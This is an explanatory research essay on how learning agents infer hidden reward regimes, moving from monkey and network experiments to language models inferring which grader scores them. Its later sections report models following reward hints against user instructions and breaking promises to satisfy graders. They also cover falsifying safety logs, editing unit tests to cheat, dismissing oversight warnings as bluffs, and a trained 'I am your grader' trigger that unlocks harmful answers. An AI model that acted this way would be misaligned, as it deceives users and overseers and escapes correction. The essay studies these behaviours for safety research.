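The inferring agent raises its rating of long answers at once, and after two failures it prefers them without having tried one. The value learner would need 14 failures in a row to reach the same preference, and its rating of long answers would still be 0.20.

Choices alone may not distinguish a value learner from an agent that infers the regime, because a value learner that moves its estimate 60% of the way towards each outcome also prefers long answers after two failures. A third option would help, such as medium answers that earn 1 with probability 0.4 in both regimes. When short answers fail, the value learner would turn to medium ones, its second-best option so far, while the inferring agent would go directly to long ones.

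*A Pallidus-Habenula-Dopamine Pathway Signals Inferred Stimulus Values* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2010) measured this difference in four monkeys. On each trial a target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the monkey had to look at it. For 24 trials one side earned apple juice and the other earned nothing, and then the rewards swapped sides without notice. The monkeys could not choose the target, so the researchers measured how they valued each side from their reaction times and the activity of reward-related neurons.

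The second trial after a swap was the important one. If the target was on the same side as in the first trial, the monkey had already experienced its new value. If it was on the other side, the monkey could only infer the new value. The researchers calculated a reversal index for each case:

RI = (D_now − D_before) / (D_after − D_before)

D is the difference in response between the rewarded and unrewarded targets. D_before is its value just before the monkey learns of the swap, and D_after is its value once learning is complete. An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In the grader example, a similar index for the ratings after two failures would be 0.57 for both short and long answers in the inferring agent, but 0.25 for short answers and 0 for long ones in the value learner.

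Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that all three groups of neurons they recorded, including dopamine neurons, reflected both experienced and inferred values. In some animals the neurons reflected experienced values more strongly, and those animals adjusted their behaviour faster after direct experience. The signature of inference is therefore measurable, but an agent can combine inference with value learning, so a test should measure how much it uses each.

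Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on the same task and froze its weights. The network's reward prediction errors showed the same inferred-value effect. At the start of each trial, its internal activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which side currently earned the reward, and switched to the other cluster after a single reversal trial. The network did not reproduce the weaker response to inferred values that the dopamine recordings showed.

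Wang and colleagues' earlier network, from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, passed a different test, in which repeating a rewarded action can be the wrong response. Action A leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y otherwise, and action B does the reverse. In each episode, one of the two states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If A leads to Y and the agent is rewarded there, a simple value learner becomes more likely to repeat A. An agent that has inferred that Y is the better state should instead choose B, which usually leads to Y. The network did this with its weights frozen.

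Other simple strategies can pass the untried-option test. The repeat-or-switch rule changes to long answers after one failed short answer, though it keeps no belief about the regime. A single failure after a run of successes distinguishes it from an agent with the exact belief, which would write another short answer. A value learner can also pass if it raises its estimate for one length whenever it lowers the other. Such a learner has the relation between the regimes built in, so it differs from an inferring agent only in degree.

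Researchers can compare these explanations by fitting each to the full sequence of choices. *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference* did this with people's choices in a task with two hidden "seasons". It tested a Bayesian model that allows for reversals, three value learners (one of which updated its values for both seasons together), and a rule that used only the last outcome. The comparison favoured the Bayesian model over the value learners.

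### Memorised schedules

An agent may also have learned when switches happen. In the monkey experiment, every block lasted 24 trials, and the animals had completed about 30,000 trials before the recordings. An animal that counted trials could have changed its expectations before the first trial of a new block, so the responses on that trial can help check for this. *Reward-related choices determine information timing and flow across macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* describes a design in which each reversal happens on a random trial between the 30th and the 50th, which makes counting less useful.

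The clearest test for an agent trained on switches every 20 answers is to leave out a switch. An agent that relies on the schedule will change its answer length after 20 answers even though the current length is still earning rewards. If it changes back after a failure or two, it is combining the schedule with evidence, as an exact Bayesian agent trained on that schedule would. If it keeps the wrong length until the next scheduled switch, it is ignoring the evidence.

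### Cues that conflict or carry no information

Making an agent's two cues conflict shows how much weight it gives to each. In the earlier tag example, where each conversation has one fixed preference and tags are right 90% of the time, the agent should stop following a tag that indicates short answers after two failures. If tags had been right 99% of the time in training, the agent should stop after four.

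An agent that never changes relies on the tag alone. One that changes after two failures may be weighing the evidence, or it may have learned to change after any two failures. Training separate networks with different tag reliabilities can distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that weighs the evidence should take longer to change if its tags were more reliable in training. Even then, the network may have memorised the right response to each conflict it met in training, so some of the test conflicts should be new to it.

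One way to test whether the agent depends on its reward input is to replace the rewards with scores recorded in an unrelated run, which look normal but carry no information about the current regime. This is better than setting the input to zero, which the network may treat as a series of failures. In the grader example, the average true reward should then fall to 0.5. If it stays higher, the agent has another cue, such as the user's wording or a predictable schedule. A fall to 0.5 shows that the agent was using its rewards, but it doesn't establish that the agent maintains a belief, because the repeat-or-switch rule would fail in the same way.

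### Unseen switching rates and new regimes

To test whether an agent adjusts to an unfamiliar switching rate, the experimenter can train it at a rate of 0.05 and test it at 0.005. Average reward is a poor measure here too, because an exact agent earns 0.76 if it keeps assuming 0.05 and 0.78 if it assumes the correct rate. A better measure is the number of failures it takes to change the agent's choice, which should rise from two to four if the agent infers that switches have become rarer. If the number stays at two, the agent may still be inferring the regime but assuming a fixed switching rate, which is all that training at a single rate would have taught it.

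A rise in the fitted learning rate could come from the method of analysis. Wang and colleagues checked for this in their 2016 study, which had found that the network learned faster in episodes with frequent jumps. They applied the same analysis to a value learner with a constant learning rate, and allowing separate rates did not improve the fit. The fitting method was therefore unlikely to explain the difference in the network's behaviour.

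A new regime tests whether the agent can do more than recognise familiar ones. Suppose a network can write short, medium or long answers but has trained only with graders who prefer short or long ones. In the new regime, medium answers earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. An agent that has learned to recognise only the two original regimes will switch between short and long answers and average 0.2, while a value learner that sometimes experiments will eventually find medium answers. An agent can therefore fail this test even if it infers the training regimes perfectly, and one that succeeds may do so only through gradual value learning. If the agent succeeds, the experimenter can bring the new regime back later and check whether it recovers faster than it did the first time.

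Monkeys' behavior also depends on familiarity. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, two monkeys chose between images worth one to five drops of juice, and the order of values reversed during the session. With a new set of images, they took 80 to 90 trials to learn the values and another 30 to 50 to adapt to the reversal. A preprint of the study compared a model based on learning from experience with one based on inference. The learning model explained the monkeys' choices better when the images were new, and the inference model explained them better when the monkeys had used the same images throughout the experiments.

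## Language models and changing graders

During one training run, unit tests may score a language model's code, a second model may check its essays against a rubric, and a reward model fitted to human ratings may score its conversations. If each grader counts as a regime, the conditions under which agents learn to infer the current regime should help predict when a language model learns to infer which grader is scoring it and adjust its behaviour.

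### Graders as regimes

An episode here is usually one task. The training software draws a prompt, the model writes a response, perhaps using tools along the way, and the grader attached to the prompt scores it. The formal model carries over unevenly:

| Hidden-regime model | Language-model training | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A few recurring regimes | Unit tests, reward models, judges with rubrics | Good for graders that score many tasks, poor for a rubric written for one prompt |
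| A regime that lasts for an episode | One grader per task | Good, which makes this a latent MDP |
| Switching that the agent can't influence | The software picks the next task | Fails if the rubric changes in response to the model's answers, or if the model can edit the tests |
| Cues in the input | Wording, format, available tools, visible test files | Good, and the cues are often strong |
| Past rewards in the input | Scores go only to the learning algorithm | Usually fails |
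| Memory | The context, which starts afresh with each task | Good within a task |

A rubric is a list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k s(c_k, x, y)

where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Some methods apply one set of principles to every prompt, which amounts to a single regime. Others generate a rubric for each prompt. In that case the criteria may recur even if no whole rubric does, and the prompt is the main evidence about which of them apply. A third group revises the rubric as the model improves, so the model's own answers influence the regime.

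A model gains less from inferring the grader when the rubrics mostly agree. Suppose two equally common rubrics both give correctness a weight of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to brevity in one and to detail in the other. A model that always gives correct, brief answers earns 0.9 on average, and knowing which rubric applies would add only 0.1.

A model that never sees its scores can infer less about which grader is in use. Suppose one of the two graders from the running example scores a whole conversation, and the format of the prompt indicates the right one 90% of the time. A model that follows the format without seeing its scores averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 per answer. But in one conversation in ten the format is misleading, and the model averages 0.2 to the end because it never learns that its answers are failing. An agent that saw its scores would stop relying on the format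 after two failures, as in the earlier tag example. Some tasks do provide evidence of failure, for example when a coding agent runs the tests and sees them fail.

A language model also starts with knowledge that the agents in earlier sections lacked. Its pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train models, so it can associate a coding task with unit tests before any test has scored it. This knowledge is stored in the weights rather than given in the input, so it is not itself a cue, but it lets the model use ordinary features of a prompt as cues. A model can also have true or false beliefs about a grader's preferences that it did not get from being graded.

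To serve its current grader, a model has to identify the grader and know what that grader rewards. An experimenter can change the evidence in the prompt or what the model has learned about the grader.

### Reasoning about graders

Models that train on scored tasks can come to reason more about the scoring. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints of o3, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The checkpoints come from a period of reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task presents, such as wondering whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut.

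Metagaming increased over this stretch of training in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model considers whether it is in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. This narrower kind stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length barely changed.

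The incentives in a task affected how much the model reasoned about evaluation. In one version of a test, the prompt included a warning that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment. The model reasoned more about evaluation over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the same threshold would block deployment.

More reasoning about graders did not always change what the model did. In a test that asks for a private survey answer and then a copy for a safety board, the model considered more and more possibilities about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended near where it started. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore separate metagaming from reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, and it can also act on a belief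 about its grader that it never writes down.

Later training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with the deployment threshold, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in that last test had become honest for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming reasoning.

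Examining a network's internal activity can help reveal reasoning that the model does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so at least some of the rewarded behaviour depended on that representation.

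### A hint that contradicts the instruction

A more direct test gives the model an instruction and a conflicting hint about the reward. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 post about the same line of checkpoints, tests many versions of this conflict. It compares how often an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3 follow the hint despite the instruction. The late checkpoint did so most often under every paraphrase of the instruction, although the wording greatly affected the rates.

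Renaming the field that contains the hint tests whether the model responds to the meaning of the field's name. The model followed the hint when the field was called "reward", and increasingly did so for "score" and "grade" as training went on. It did not follow the hint when the name was "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". A model that followed any metadata would have treated all these names alike. The late checkpoint also followed hints written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding them step by step in its chain of thought.

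The model may also have followed the hint because it was confused about what the user wanted, so some prompts stated that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time.

Other prompts announced that a given percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. If the model believed this and expected checked responses to be rewarded only for following the instructions, and unchecked ones only for following the hint, it should have followed the hint only when the percentage was below 50%. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to the percentage but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that a person would read its reasoning. In some of these cases, it had persuaded itself that the warning was a bluff.

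This shows a weakness of any test that puts the information in the prompt, since the experimenter can't control whether the model believes it. A model may also suspect that it is being tested and do what it thinks the tester wants, which can look like following the user. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was shown a conflict between a grader and users, treated it as a test, and wrote code in the users' preferred style.

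### Contrastive belief tests

Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through finetuning. They have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that treat an invented fact as true. One set might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. They then train the model under study to predict this text, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

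A belief about the grader alone was not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what a grader likes might also infer that users like it, and comply for the users' sake.

The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f while another authority D prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

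gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model with a strong habit, such as always using double quotation marks, has a gap near zero because it behaves the same way in both copies.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main tests used three style features of code: list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping on them. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, the tests required 36 finetuned copies of each of four o3 checkpoints.

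Højmark and colleagues ran these copies on 14 coding evaluations. Four were general, ranging from short Python problems to multi-step programming exercises. The other ten were small coding tasks set in ethically loaded situations, such as deciding whether to switch off an oversight monitor, but only the style of the code counted. Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

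The increase was clear on the short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises, but smaller and less certain on the multi-step exercises and on a task that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

Broken Promises also provided a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its coding task without it. Here the documents set honesty against task completion, and the model broke its promise at these rates:

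| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. When the grader and the leadership wanted different things, the late checkpoint usually did what the grader wanted, breaking its promise when only the leadership wanted honesty and keeping it when only the grader did.

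The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, probably because they made honesty more salient in general. The gap in the log-falsification test was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

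This tests whether the model's behaviour depends on its stored knowledge of what the grader rewards. It is not quite a test of a regime-following policy as defined so far, because finetuning changes the weights, whereas a context-contrast test varies the evidence in the input.

### How far to trust the measure

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

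On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, although training had moved it towards users. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version learned the preference it was trained on less well than the other versions learned theirs. The measure is therefore more convincing for comparing a model before and after training than for ranking the authorities within one model.

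A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b showed an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, up from 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's separate impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

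Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before their method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training failed to instill the beliefs. The models often failed to recall the planted facts in more complex tasks. Finetuning may also have changed more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. Documents about one authority may have been more persuasive than those about another, though that can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

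The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, tested mostly on short coding problems and before safety training. It doesn't show how large the effect is in the released o3 or later models. More capable models may also detect false beliefs planted in them.

### A user who claims to be the grader

A third way to test a model is to tell it who is scoring it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mainly studies models first trained to follow a written constitution and then rewarded for breaking its rules. One additional experiment uses the original gpt-oss-20b, without the constitution training, and tells it who is supposedly grading it.

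In that experiment, some requests begin with a paragraph in which the user claims to be John, one of the model's graders, who gives low scores to hedging and wants the conversation kept secret. Training rewarded the model for fully answering harmful requests when this paragraph was present and for refusing them when it was absent. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and under 1% without it.

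Partway through, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the paragraph, and then stopped. It seems to have first learned to comply more generally, and later to do so only when the paragraph was present. By the end, the model's reasoning cited the grader's wish for full answers before 94% of the harmful answers, and mentioned that the conversation might be a test before 22% of them.

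Training taught the model to treat the paragraph as a cue for this behavior, which can look like serving its current grader. Khursheed and colleagues obtained a similar result with a cue that does not mention a grader. They rewarded harmful answers only when requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. Harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, while the model continued to refuse almost all the plain versions. A model can learn to depend on a claim about its grader as it would on any other reliable cue.

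Testing the model on altered versions of the paragraph can help distinguish the two explanations. The behaviour carried over to similar paragraphs, including a paraphrase without the original key words, so the model had learned to respond to more than an exact string. It carried over less to versions in which the user denied being a grader.

The most informative variant keeps the whole original paragraph and adds that John is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. A model that answers only to earn John's approval would have no reason to comply, whereas one that had learned the paragraph as a password should still comply because the paragraph is intact. Neither outcome would be conclusive, since a model might comply because it still treats the conversation as possibly scored, or refuse because the addition makes the prompt look unfamiliar. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model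 this way, and they discuss only the broad pattern across the variants, which is more carry-over to similar paragraphs and less to denials.

### What the sensitivity means

The simplest reading of these results is that the late o3 checkpoint had learned to infer what its grader would reward and to provide it. It may instead have learned a narrower habit of using hints about scoring, or had some other goal and treated approval as a means to it.

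A habit of using hints could explain much of the behaviour in the toy environment. It explains the contrastive tests less well, because the coding prompts in those tests did not mention the grader's invented preferences. To explain those results, the habit would have to be something like "in coding tasks, recall what graders like and do it", which is close to the first reading. It would also differ from the heuristics that Højmark and colleagues do not count as reward-seeking, such as always skipping difficult tests, because new beliefs about the grader would not change a rule like that.

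The first reading also needs limits. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they chose coding partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there. A model that searched for a hidden grader in every conversation would be a poor assistant, and the available samples suggest that such searching is rare. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of recent internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures count only reasoning that the models wrote down, and come from models that had finished safety training.

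People disagree most about whether approval was the checkpoint's goal or a means to another goal. In the discussion beneath *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one critic argued that a model with long-term aims would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for almost no benefit and developers could easily train the behaviour away. The critic therefore thought the test worked rather like an honesty test, and that the model had revealed an interest in reward on the current task.

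The reply was that the model had little reason to see this as a risk. Its training so far had not penalised it for looking misaligned. In its reasoning, it often concluded that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended it to use the hint. It could also have judged, perhaps correctly, that such a minor offence would not lead to expensive retraining. And a model that first pursued reward as a means to another goal might start pursuing it by habit, without thinking of that goal each time. The critic accepted that the reasoning was messy but still thought following the hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

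For this checkpoint, the critic's conclusion seems more likely. Even the reply's defender doubted that the model was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long tasks. But the reply weakens the general inference, because if getting caught has no serious consequences, a schemer and a model that simply wants reward have the same reason to follow the hint. Asking the model about its motives didn't help much, because questions that touched on reward made it reason at length about what the questioner wanted to hear.

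The two also disagreed about safety training. The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, and the critic thought it did so mostly for the right reasons. The other replied that the released model still cheats on tasks in ordinary use, and that it behaves well in some tests partly because it recognises them as tests. Both could be right, since training can remove most of a tendency while teaching the model to hide the rest.

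The readings lead to different predictions when the grader is absent or powerless. A model that wants approval on the current task has nothing to aim for if it believes nobody is scoring it. A model that follows hints out of habit will keep following them wherever the prompt resembles its training tasks. A model that uses approval to protect another goal will behave well as long as it thinks someone could retrain it. Researchers could test these predictions by using contrastive documents to teach one copy of a model that a certain kind of conversation is never scored or used for training, and another copy that it is.

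### Whether switching graders is the cause

None of these studies varied how often the grader changed during training, so they don't show that switching rewards caused the sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the main cause is reinforcement learning on task outcomes, because tracking the grader earns high scores in many different environments. That argument fits the conditions for regime inference. But the late o3 checkpoint had received more reinforcement learning than the early one, and its sensitivity might have grown as much under a single grader.

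Redwood's cheating models are some evidence that switching isn't necessary. Their training consisted of coding tasks scored by unit tests, yet the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose by 53 points. However, that model leaned towards the grader from the start, so earlier training may have supplied the concept that this training strengthened.

A matched experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions, with the same number of updates, and vary only how the graders behave. Suppose every prompt names either grader A or grader B, each question appears with both names, and the rewards are those of the running example. Four versions of the training would separate the main explanations:

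| Version | What the graders reward | Best fixed policy | Best policy that uses the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference | Both reward short answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | A rewards short answers and B long ones, within every batch | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Long blocks | As in the mixed version, but A scores the first half of training and B the second | 0.80 in each half, with a different length | 0.80 |
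| Uninformative names | Both preferences occur in every batch, unrelated to the name | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the mixed version rewards the model for using the grader's name. After training, the experimenter would give every copy contrastive documents about a new grader C and a feature not involved in training, such as quotation marks. If switching produces a general tendency to serve the current grader, the mixed copies should have the largest gap in favour of C. If they respond to the names A and B but are no more sensitive to C than the other copies, they have learned only which length goes with which name.

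The experimenter should measure the gap before training too, since some models already favour the grader. Each version should also be repeated several times, because Lange and Sprekeler found that identical training can produce different policies near the point where adapting becomes worthwhile. Varying the block length would show how fast the grader has to change. Ku and colleagues varied it with changing labels in small networks, but not with graders.

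Khursheed and colleagues' experiments with rewritten requests come close to the mixed version. Every training step included the same requests in plain and mathematical form, with opposite rewards for answering the harmful ones, and the model learned to use the form as a cue. In a follow-up with the character-trained models, one judge scored answers to the plain prompts for following the constitution, while another scored answers to the rewritten ones for helpfulness. After 60 steps, models with one constitution gave harmful answers to 25–31% of rewritten requests, while models with the other two did so for 45–65%.

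They also reversed the judges on the harmless prompts, while still rewarding harmful answers to rewritten requests. The ranges were then 19–32% for the first constitution and 24–70% for the other two. The results overlap so much that it is hard to attribute any difference to which judge scored which form, and each constitution had only one character training run. More importantly for the question of switching, both arrangements alternated the judges within every step. Training with each of the same two judges in long, separate blocks, then testing all the models with contrastive documents about a new grader, would supply the missing comparison.
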